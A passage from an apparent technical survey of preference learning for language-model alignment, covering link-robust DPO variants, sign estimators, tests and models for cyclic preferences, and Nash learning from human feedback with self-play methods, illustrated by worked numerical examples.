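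Small errors in the estimated link have little effect near the right policy, because the true link maximises the expected likelihood there and a small change to it has no first-order effect. In Kallus's bound, the link estimate contributes the square of its error, plus the product of that error and the rate at which it changes with the policy. If the error and its rate of change are both 0.1, the contribution is about 0.02, up to a constant.

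The estimated link function doesn't have to be increasing, so a policy that reverses every preference fits the data as well as the correct one. After training, the developer therefore checks whether larger gaps correspond to more wins, and reverses the sign of every gap if they don't.

### Ranking pairs against pairs

RSPO learns a policy without estimating the link. Let h_i be the log-ratio gap between the preferred and the rejected response in comparison i. If the link is symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses turns p into 1 − p, RSPO maximises the share of all pairs of comparisons (i, j) for which h_i + h_j is positive.

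Ordinary pair accuracy treats gaps of 3 and −1 the same as gaps of 1 and −3, as one success and one error. RSPO accepts the first combination and rejects the second, so it favours policies with small gaps where annotators often disagree and large gaps where they rarely do. Any increasing function of the true gaps maximises this objective, but the three-response argument again rules out all of these functions except multiples of the gaps.

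The tradeoff is that RSPO has a weaker guarantee than OSPO. For one flexible class of policies, the bound on OSPO's error shrinks as n^(−1/4) and the bound on RSPO's as n^(−1/12), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

For training, Kallus replaces the count of accepted combinations with a logistic loss, which gives pairs-of-pairs DPO:

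average over all i and j of log(1 + exp(−(h_i + h_j))).

Ordinary DPO with τ = 1 averages log(1 + exp(−h_i)). A batch of B comparisons now supplies B² terms, though no new labels.

The logistic loss also makes the learned policy depend on the link again. If two comparisons have preference probabilities p and p′, the odds that the first response wins both rather than loses both are pp′/((1 − p)(1 − p′)). The logistic loss is lowest when the two gaps sum to the logarithm of these odds. Setting each gap to the log-odds of its own comparison achieves this for every pair of comparisons at once. Pairs-of-pairs DPO therefore has the same optimum as DPO if the network can give each comparison its own gap. On the two prompts above, it would learn gaps of 0.24 and 2.76.

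When several responses share scores, the two losses can have different optima, and both depend on the link function. In the example with three responses, the log-odds of 0.24 and 0.24 do not add up to 2.76, so no scores can produce all three. Kallus notes that his theorem for RSPO covers the exact count and is not a guarantee for the logistic version. Calibration theory connects the two losses only when the logistic loss is close to its unrestricted minimum.

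### Two experiments with simulated labels

Kallus first tested the methods on synthetic data with 10 possible actions, which play the role of responses. A randomly chosen neural network defined the true rewards, and the reference policy was uniform. Labels came from the link in the opening example, but with the shift varied from 0, which makes the link logistic, to the original 1.5. Each run used 1,000 labelled pairs, and he repeated every setting 1,000 times.

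With a KL budget of 0.2, all methods did well under the logistic link. As the shift grew, reward fell for both DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO, although the latter tolerated small shifts better. OSPO performed best throughout, while PSPO's reward was lower but nearly constant across shifts. The conditions favoured the new methods, because the trained policies had the same architecture as the network that defined the rewards and so were certain to be able to represent the best policy.

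In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and a separate reward model supplied their true rewards. Kallus drew the labels from a similar family of shifted links and repeated each setting four times. The methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the shift grew. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods here, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results.

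This is weak evidence about the link. Each run used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons (100 batches of four pairs), and the evaluation covered only 64 prompts from the same set. When training starts from the reference policy, the first gradient of pairs-of-pairs DPO points in the same direction as DPO's and is twice as long. The directions stay similar while the gaps are small. In such a short run, the advantage of pairs-of-pairs DPO may come from optimisation and have little to do with the link.

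### When pairs do not share a link

All three methods still require a reward for each response and a single link function for every pair. Suppose two pairs each have a reward difference of 1, but people disagree more about the second, perhaps because they judge it on humour and the first on accuracy. If individual judgements of the difference are normally distributed around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second, 98% of people will prefer the higher-reward response in the first pair and 69% in the second. A method that fits one link to both pairs must estimate a larger reward difference for the first.

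If the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, PSPO, OSPO and RSPO may each produce a different approximation, and Kallus has no guarantee for any of them. A class that is too flexible also causes a problem. If each pair has one label and the network can fit every label, a link that jumps from 0 to 1 at h = 0 gives all the labels probability 1. Every policy that orders the training pairs correctly then has the same perfect likelihood under PSPO, so the labels no longer determine the sizes of the gaps. Kallus's proofs exclude this case by limiting the complexity of the class.

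Maximum-score methods drop the assumption that all pairs share one link function. Charles Manski introduced them in 1975 for choices between two options. They assume only that the majority prefers the response with the higher reward, so the size of the majority can vary from pair to pair for any reason. They choose the reward function that predicts the most labels correctly.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, their relative weights can be inferred from majority preferences. For example, if the majority switches sides where a gain of 2 points in accuracy offsets a loss of 3 points in brevity, accuracy must have 1.5 times the weight of brevity. With a flexible neural reward, many functions with very different reward gaps between responses produce the same majorities, so Kallus doubts that this approach can identify the best policy in general.

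The method also learns slowly. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, against four times for ordinary maximum likelihood. They give two conditions under which a smooth loss, such as the logistic one, would find the same weights at the faster rate. First, the choice probability must depend only on the reward difference. Second, among pairs with the same reward difference, the average of any other weighted sum of the feature differences must be proportional to that reward difference. Feature differences that follow a normal distribution centred on zero meet the second condition.

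In that case, a wrong link doesn't necessarily harm the policy, because DPO's logistic loss still recovers the correct relative weights and a KL budget can set the scale. But the result assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, and the features of real responses may not be distributed as it requires.

### The sign estimator for mixed populations

A population with different tastes usually violates the shared-link assumption, because people disagree more about some pairs than others. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that each person follows Bradley–Terry with a personal reward function, and try to recover the average of these functions.

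Standard reward learning gets this average wrong. For normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues prove that it weights each person by the average variance of that person's choices, so people with strong preferences count for less. The variance is 0.0099 for someone who chooses one response 99% of the time and 0.24 for someone who chooses it 60% of the time.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, assumes that personal rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every person who values a response more than average, another values it less by the same amount. If two responses have equal average reward, these differences cancel and the vote splits evenly. Raising one response's average reward moves the vote in its favour, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average. The sign estimator uses this fact in a maximum-score method, which replaces the logistic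 loss with a count of wrongly predicted labels. For linear rewards, it recovers the direction of the average weights, with an error that shrinks at roughly the cube-root rate.

The sign estimator relies on symmetry. In an example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard reward learning, most people gain slightly from a response and a minority loses a lot. If 70% gain 1 unit and 30% lose 5, the average is −0.8, yet the response wins 51% of the votes. Standard reward learning and the sign estimator would both favour the response because it wins a narrow majority.

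The sign estimator did well in a simulation that did not enforce symmetry. Aouad and colleagues took 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another. They fitted a linear reward to each persona's probabilities, drew labels from these rewards, and tried to recover the average reward. Compared with standard reward learning, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups, although that method used data on which labels came from the same person. But the simulated people followed linear Bradley–Terry rewards exactly, so the test doesn't show how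 the estimator performs on other kinds of choice.

Minimising the count exactly is intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues approximate it with a smooth S-shaped curve that they make steeper during training. They avoid the logistic loss because it would essentially turn the method back into standard reward learning.

### Comparing policies instead of responses

Majority votes can carry information about the size of reward differences if people judge many responses at once. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses this in a method that collects new labels throughout training. Each step changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and samples a batch of responses from both the old and new versions. Evaluators vote on which batch is better overall, and the policy moves in the random direction if the new version wins the majority, or in the opposite direction if it loses.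 The method never estimates the link function, but it requires the function to be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

Batches matter because a change can win most individual comparisons and still lower the average reward. For example, a change that gains 1 unit on 80% of prompts and loses 10 on the rest lowers the average by 1.2, but under a logistic link it wins 58% of comparisons made one prompt at a time. Someone who could judge the average quality of a large batch would usually reject the change.

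Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average over large batches accurately. In their analysis, smaller batches make it harder to tell two similar policies apart, and more votes don't remove that limit. Their error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it gives little information about a language model with billions of them.

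## Preference models without a score for each response

The methods in the previous section don't need a known link function, but they still assign each response a reward, and some preferences can't be represented this way. If most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, then a would have to score above b, b above c, and c above a, which is impossible whatever the link function. Other preferences can be represented by scores but still violate Bradley–Terry because their link function isn't logistic.

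### Adding log-odds around a triangle

Wills and colleagues test for Bradley–Terry with the sum of log-odds introduced earlier. If f(a, b) is the log-odds that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a to b, the sum is

f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a).

This sum is zero under Bradley–Terry, and the converse also holds. If the sum is zero for every triple, we can pick any response z and score each response a by r(a) = f(a, z). The triple a, b, z then gives f(a, b) = f(a, z) − f(b, z) = r(a) − r(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

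Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over three responses drawn independently from μ. Squaring keeps positive and negative sums from cancelling, so triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds for the responses that μ can produce.

The table gives two cases in which it fails, with the best Bradley–Terry fit when all three pairs have equal weight.

| Case | a over b | b over c | a over c | Sum | Fitted probabilities |
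|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.216 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Consistent ordering | 60% | 60% | 90% | −1.386 | 68%, 68%, 82% |

Bradley–Terry cannot represent a cycle in which each response beats the next 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. It can also fail when there is no cycle. In one example, most people prefer a to b and b to c, and 90% prefer a to c, but the first two preference rates imply a rate of only 69.2% for a over c under Bradley–Terry.

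The consistent ordering has the larger sum in absolute value, although it contains no cycle. It can also be represented by scores, with gaps of 1 between neighbours and a link function that gives 60% at a gap of 1 and 90% at a gap of 2. Triangle-curl therefore measures departure from Bradley–Terry, including departures caused by a wrong link function, rather than how cyclic the preferences are. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, make a similar distinction between a cyclic component in the data and the majority cycles it may cause.

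Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, find the best-fitting scores and measure the largest error they leave on any pair. Applied to log-odds for three responses, this error is a third of the absolute value of the sum around the triangle, or 0.41 for the cycle and 0.46 for the ordering. Triangle-curl shrinks when such triples are rare, but the largest error does not.

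### What a larger network leaves in place

Wills and colleagues use two terms to bound the lowest excess DPO loss a network can reach. The first is one eighth of the mean squared difference between the network's score gaps and the ideal ones, where a response's ideal score is its average log-odds against opponents drawn from μ. The second is triangle-curl divided by 24. A larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small, but the second depends only on the annotators and μ.

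For the 60% cycle with uniform μ, three independent draws are all different with probability 2/9, so triangle-curl is 2/9 × 1.216², or 0.329. The ideal scores are all equal, which any network can produce, so the first term is zero and the upper bound on the excess loss is 0.0137. The actual excess loss is 0.0134. If the network's predictions also stay between 40% and 60%, the lower bound is about 0.009.

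The result is less informative about how large a network must be. The proof covers ReLU networks, a simple type, and assumes that the ideal scores vary smoothly with the input. Even then, if the input has 100 dimensions, doubling the product of depth and width lowers the bound on the first term by less than 3%.

### When a dataset admits scores

For each pair of responses y and y′ in the recorded comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues take the ratio of how often y beats y′ to how often y′ beats y. They prove that Bradley–Terry can represent the data if and only if each response y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that this ratio equals h(y)/h(y′) for every pair that occurs.

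Pairs that are never compared do not constrain the Bradley–Terry model. If a developer collects labels from the cyclic population on a against b and b against c, but never on c against a, the model fits those labels perfectly but predicts that 69% of the population prefer a to c, when only 40% do.

They also show that the condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses come from two independent distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. For example, a developer might skip annotation and record a strong model's answer as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. If the strong model gives an answer 50% of the time and the weak one gives it 20% of the time, the answer's score is log 2.5, or 0.92. Bradley–Terry holds by construction, but the score measures how typical an answer is of one model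 relative to the other, so a good fit to such data is no evidence that people's preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

When no such numbers exist, training settles on the closest fit, as described earlier, which gives the fitted values in the table above.

### Networks that read both responses

A general preference model takes two responses and returns a preference probability without scoring each response separately. This gives it much more freedom than a Bradley–Terry model. Fang and colleagues point out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities, while Bradley–Terry has n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and 9 parameters.

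The most direct design gives a language model the prompt and both responses as one text and trains it to predict the preferred one. Koriyama and Liang describe fitting the model by maximum likelihood, where a network U scores the pair and a link such as the logistic function turns that score into a preference probability. If U is restricted to the difference between separate scores for each response, the method becomes ordinary reward modelling.

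The output of a network that reads two responses in sequence can depend on their order. Developers shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the output remains highly asymmetric. Running the network in both orders and averaging the log-odds, with the sign of the second reversed, removes the asymmetry but doubles the computation. Ranking 100 responses by comparing every pair already takes 4,950 runs, and using both orders raises this to 9,900.

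### Preference embeddings

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this cost. Their model reads each response once, together with the prompt, and converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of a over b are

s(a, b) = λ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁),

where λ depends on the prompt. Swapping a and b changes only the sign, so the two preference probabilities always add up to 1. Longer embeddings add one such term for each further pair of numbers, each with its own λ. One hundred responses take 100 runs of the network, and the 4,950 comparisons are then simple arithmetic. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes λ(a₁ − b₁), which is Bradley–Terry.

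In practice the model scales each embedding to length 1, so a two-number embedding is a point on a circle, and s is λ times the sine of the angle from a to b. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and λ = 0.468 makes each beat the next 60% of the time. Two-number embeddings can't represent the ordering with 60%, 60% and 90%, because the log-odds of a over c can't exceed the sum of the other two log-odds. Four-number embeddings can represent both the cycle and this ordering. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough embeddings can represent any table of finite log-odds.

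Representing a cycle together with a response that beats all its members is harder. On the circle, a response beats only those within the half-turn ahead of it, so no fourth response can beat all three members of the cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for every fixed embedding length, some cycle exists for which no response can beat every member. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference to the embedding formula. The embedding part is bounded, so a response with a high enough score beats all the others.

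On artificial data with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the hybrid learned faster than an embedding model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

### Benchmark results

Both studies trained preference models on about 80,000 comparisons. The table shows average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks, using the best embedding length in each case.

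| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | Embedding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85% | 82.29% | |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56% | 91.90% | |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The embedding model's large gain with Gemma-2B on the first benchmark nearly disappears on the second. With Llama, the hybrid beats Bradley–Terry by less than one percentage point, and small design choices change the score by about as much. For example, removing the length constraint from a longer hybrid embedding raised its score from 70.67% to 71.25%.

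These benchmarks also can't show whether representing cyclic preferences helps. RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, and two responses can't form a cycle. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, which only requires a single score for each. Any gain on these benchmarks probably comes from how the models learn or generalise.

Zhang and colleagues tested cycles directly on four datasets they built from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The embedding model predicted 100% of the preferences, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best possible. The embedding model can therefore learn cycles, but the researchers created these cycles by selecting which comparisons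 to include, rather than finding them in people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each of the two kinds of preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. In all 12 pairs of runs, the policy trained with the embedding-based model beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than the other policy did. But its answers were longer, and after a correction for length it did worse than the other policy in 10 of the 12 pairs.

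### Cycles and noise

Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, which makes it hard to find out how often human judgements of responses form cycles. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky as evidence of cyclic human preferences, but their own tests of cycles use constructed data.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a study of long answers to questions, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) measured how often AI judges' preferences formed cycles. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on another dataset.

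Errors alone could explain such rates. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking of three responses but independently gets each pair wrong with probability e. The three answers then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is about 5% for e = 5% and 16% for e = 20%. A judge who answers at random produces cycles 25% of the time.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The earlier example of independent 20% errors also gave 68% agreement, and such errors would make 16% of triples look cyclic even if nobody had cyclic preferences. But with so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points.

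Results across judges also suggest that non-transitivity comes from errors. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's judgements generally became less transitive as the compared models came closer in quality, where mistakes are easiest to make. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less transitive throughout, which the paper attributes to bias. For example, a judge that always picks the first response it reads produces a cycle when the pairs appear as a–b, b–c and c–a.

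### Cycles from consistent individuals

Repeated or pooled judgements allow a better test of transitivity, because they give a probability for each pair. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) sets out two standards. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the majority preferences to contain no cycles. The mixture model requires only that each choice comes from some consistent ranking, which can differ between choices.

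The 60% cycle fails the first standard and meets the second. It can arise among fifteen annotators if four rank the responses a > b > c, four rank them b > c > a, four rank them c > a > b, and the other three rank them c > b > a, a > c > b, and b > a > c. Nine of the fifteen then prefer a to b, nine prefer b to c, and nine prefer c to a, although each annotator's own preferences are consistent.

In such a mixture, the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a can't add up to more than 2, because any consistent ranking satisfies at most two of the three statements. If each response beat the next 70% of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.1, so some individual choices would have to be cyclic. Independent errors could not produce this result, because they pull each probability towards 50%.

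Pooling the preferences of as few as three people can produce a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox, in which three groups rank the responses a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The groups can differ in size. As long as each makes up less than half of the population, a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven language models. They asked each model to compare every pair among 50 items on four tasks, using several wordings and both orders. They then measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which any preference model with scores and an increasing link must satisfy. Nearly all cases showed larger violations than sampling noise could explain, and the violations remained significant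 when the wording and order were fixed.

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a majority cycle, so these results don't measure how often such cycles occur. They do rule out a model with a single set of scores and independent noise.

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, which in most cases predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single model. For human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should spare, the mixture had three components, weighted 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favors sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favors sparing doctors and executives. The components come from a statistical fit, and the researchers did not identify corresponding groups of people.

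A model's answers can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked which of two US cities has more people, two components of the mixture fitted to its answers ranked Denver 3rd of 50, while the largest ranked it 41st. Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one ordering on three of the four tasks but still violated strong stochastic transitivity on those tasks, so the mixture does not explain every violation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across items.

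### What a general preference model still assumes

A general preference model can correctly represent a cycle in pooled preferences, whether it comes from individuals with cyclic preferences or from disagreement between individuals with consistent ones. But it needs reliable labels, perhaps more than Bradley–Terry does. If each pair has one label and a fifth of labels are wrong, the errors create false cycles in 16% of triples, and a flexible enough model can reproduce them. Bradley–Terry can't represent cycles, so it avoids this error but also misses real cycles.

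Some label errors are also systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data and found that the majority judgment on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A model trained on the unfiltered labels would learn that bias whether or not it uses scores.

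Developers can filter the data first, but this may remove the real preference cycles that the model is meant to capture. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. If that reward model gives each response one score, it will contradict at least one label in every real cycle, as well as many mistaken labels.

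The model must also generalise to pairs that nobody compared. Bradley–Terry infers a preference between a and c from comparisons of each with b. Without scores, those comparisons don't determine the preference between a and c, so the prediction depends on what the network has learned from other prompts. With only two responses per prompt, the training data never include all three comparisons among a, b and c, so they can't confirm that a predicted cycle is real.

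The probability that response A beats B and the probability that B beats A must add up to 1, even when the model computes them with the responses in opposite orders. The embedding formula guarantees this, but a network that reads both responses does not. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for Gemini-2.5 and Llama-4 and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. Accuracy can stay the same even when many verdicts reverse, because a swap can correct as many judgements as it spoils.

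## Nash learning from human feedback

A general preference model has no scores to maximise, so a developer has to choose another objective for the policy. IPO maximises the policy's average win rate against a fixed set of opponents. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed opponents with another policy that is also trained to win.

### The preference game

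Two players each choose a policy, π and π′. For every prompt, π produces a response y and π′ produces a response y′. The first player receives the preference probability p(y ≻ y′), so its average payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) = average of p(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so one player's gain is the other's loss. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π* with the highest payoff against its strongest opponent. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair (π*, π*) is a Nash equilibrium.

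Such a policy always exists when the number of possible responses is finite. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the first player has a policy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least some value v, and the second has a policy that keeps the first player's expected payoff from exceeding v. Both players have the same options, so each can guarantee v. Their payoffs add up to 1, so v is 1/2. A policy that guarantees 1/2 to one player also guarantees it to the other, so both can use the same policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use this symmetry in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to train one policy against itself instead of two against each other.

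If one response wins a majority against each of the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the earlier example, where a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% and b beats c 99%, it always gives a, whereas DPO and IPO rank b first. The comparison distribution μ does not affect the equilibrium, because the opponent chooses its own responses. If no response has a majority against all the others, the equilibrium policy has to randomise, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

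### A cycle with one lopsided preference

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. At an equilibrium that uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time, because otherwise a player could gain by using the best one more often.

- Response a gains 0.4 over an even split when it meets b and loses 0.1 when it meets c. To break even, it must meet c four times as often as b.
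- Response b gains 0.1 against c and loses 0.4 against a, so c must also be four times as likely as a.
- Response c gains 0.1 against a and loses 0.1 against b, so a and b must be equally likely.

The equilibrium probabilities are therefore 1/6 for a, 1/6 for b and 2/3 for c.

With uniform μ, the average win rates are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.5 for c, so IPO favours a. Response a has a high average because it beats b, which makes up a third of the responses drawn from μ. A competing policy would gain little by producing b that often. Against an opponent that always gives a, the best policy always gives c and wins 60% of the time.

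### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues also define a game in which each player pays for moving away from the reference policy and receives what the other player pays:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that this game has exactly one equilibrium, because the penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in its own policy. Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For example, if annotators are evenly split between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

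The regularised equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ),

where p(y ≻ π) is the average win rate of y against responses drawn from π. This is IPO's solution with the policy itself in place of μ, so the same bound on the odds applies and a certain preference can't switch off the penalty.

With only two responses, the regularised equilibrium is identical to IPO's solution, because the difference between the two responses' win rates is p − 1/2 whatever the opponent's mix, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred to the second. The equilibrium can differ from IPO's solution only when there are at least three responses.

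The table shows both solutions for the 90/60/60 cycle with a uniform reference policy. The "best reply" columns give the highest win rate an unpenalized opponent could achieve against each policy.

| τ | Equilibrium: a, b, c | Best reply | IPO: a, b, c | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36%, 30%, 34% | 58.6% | 37%, 30%, 33% | 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 39%, 13%, 48% | 52.6% | 67%, 9%, 24% | 55.8% |
| 0.01 | 19%, 15%, 66% | 50.5% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60.0% |

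At τ = 1 the penalty keeps both policies near the reference, and the choice of objective makes little difference. The equilibrium favours c over a only when τ is below about 0.16. The regularised equilibrium can be beaten at every τ in the table, so a developer who wants a policy that no other policy can beat must use a weak penalty or a different algorithm.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues compute the regularised equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a general optimisation method. Each step has a step size η and works as follows:

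1. Blend the current policy π_t with the reference policy. The blend is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find how often each response y beats responses drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply the blend's probability for y by exp(η · p(y ≻ blend)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is π_{t+1}.

The blend is both the opponent and the starting point for the update. In the 90/60/60 example with τ = 0.1, the step sizes from the convergence theorem make the first blend equal to the reference policy. The first step therefore gives IPO's policy, with 67% on a and 24% on c. The second step gives 59% and 33%, the third gives 53% and 39%, and later steps move towards the equilibrium's 39% and 48%.

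The theorem says that every step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is now the regularised equilibrium. The first term shrinks the distance to π*. It comes from blending, which pulls the policy towards the reference by the amount the penalty requires. The update could push the policy away again, but π* wins at least half the time against the blend once the penalties count, and this keeps the push below 2η². With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

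This guarantee applies to the latest policy, so the developer doesn't have to store earlier ones. But the bound is weak when τ is small. For τ = 0.008, the value used in the language-model experiments below, it is 12.5 after 10,000 steps. The theorem also assumes a separate probability for every response and exact win rates.

For a language model, Munos and colleagues approximate the blend by mixing the two models' next-token scores, as Kallus does when rescaling a policy. They also replace the full update with one gradient step. The policy samples y, the blend samples y′, and the log probability of y moves in proportion to

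p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

In this version, a separate parameter β sets the reference policy's share of the blend. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it plays against the reference policy.

### Online IPO solves the same game

Standard IPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) change only where the pairs come from. Their online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, uses a preference model to compare them, and minimises the usual IPO loss.

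If μ is the current policy, training can converge only to a policy that equals IPO's solution for that μ, which is the equilibrium condition above. Calandriello and colleagues also show that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as that of self-play in the regularised game. IPO's derivation needs two independent draws from the same distribution, which online sampling provides automatically.

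The result depends on the squared loss. Online DPO still fits the log-odds, which with two responses match the equilibrium's gap of p − 1/2 only if annotators are evenly split. When Bradley–Terry holds, the ordinary RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. So training on fresh samples isn't enough to make DPO find the Nash equilibrium.

Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples both responses from Nash-MD's mixture policy. It has the same fixed point as the gradient version of Nash-MD with the same β. When β > 0, this fixed point is not the equilibrium of the original game, but mixing it with the reference policy gives the equilibrium for a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β).

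### How the self-play methods differ

Four other methods repeatedly train a policy against its own samples. Swamy and colleagues call theirs SPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) introduced DNO, and *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced INPO. In their exact forms, SPO, SPPO and DNO make the same update when each prompt gets one response:

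π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · p(y ≻ π_t)).

They differ in how they approximate it.

| Method | What each update does | What holds the policy back |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | Reinforcement learning, with a response's share of wins as its reward | The previous policy |
| SPPO | Fits each response's log-ratio to its win rate | The previous policy |
| DNO | Fits pairs to soft labels based on win rates, or to hard labels in practice | The previous policy |
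| INPO | Fits pairs with an IPO-style squared loss | A blend of the previous and reference policies |

SPPO minimises the average of

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]².

This requires approximating the normalising constant, but it sets a target for each response separately. Wu and colleagues prefer this to a loss on pairs, which can widen the gap between two responses while both become less likely. In the 90/60/60 example, starting from the uniform policy with η = 1, the targets are 36.8%, 30.2% and 33.3%. They add up to 100.3%, so the approximation is close here.

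DNO keeps the logistic loss but gives it a soft label, the logistic function of the difference between two responses' win rates against the current policy. That difference is at most 1, so without rescaling the label never exceeds about 0.73. The practical version drops these labels. It samples several responses, has a stronger model rate them, selects pairs with clearly different ratings, and trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*). This brings back DPO's infinite target for isolated pairs, but the short training rounds limit its effect.

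INPO uses the same update as Nash-MD, except that the opponent is the current policy instead of the blend. Its loss needs only a label for each pair, so the developer doesn't have to estimate win rates.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

The update that SPO, SPPO and DNO approximate favours whatever beats the current policy. In the 90/60/60 example, a becomes more common first because it beats b so often. Then c becomes more common because it beats a, followed by b because it beats c, and then a again because it beats b.

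The policy cycles indefinitely if it starts from uniform and takes very small steps. The probabilities of a and b each swing between about 2% and 49%, and the probability of c swings between 33% and 91%. The divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) from the unregularised equilibrium stays at 0.23. With larger steps the divergence grows, so the cycle widens.

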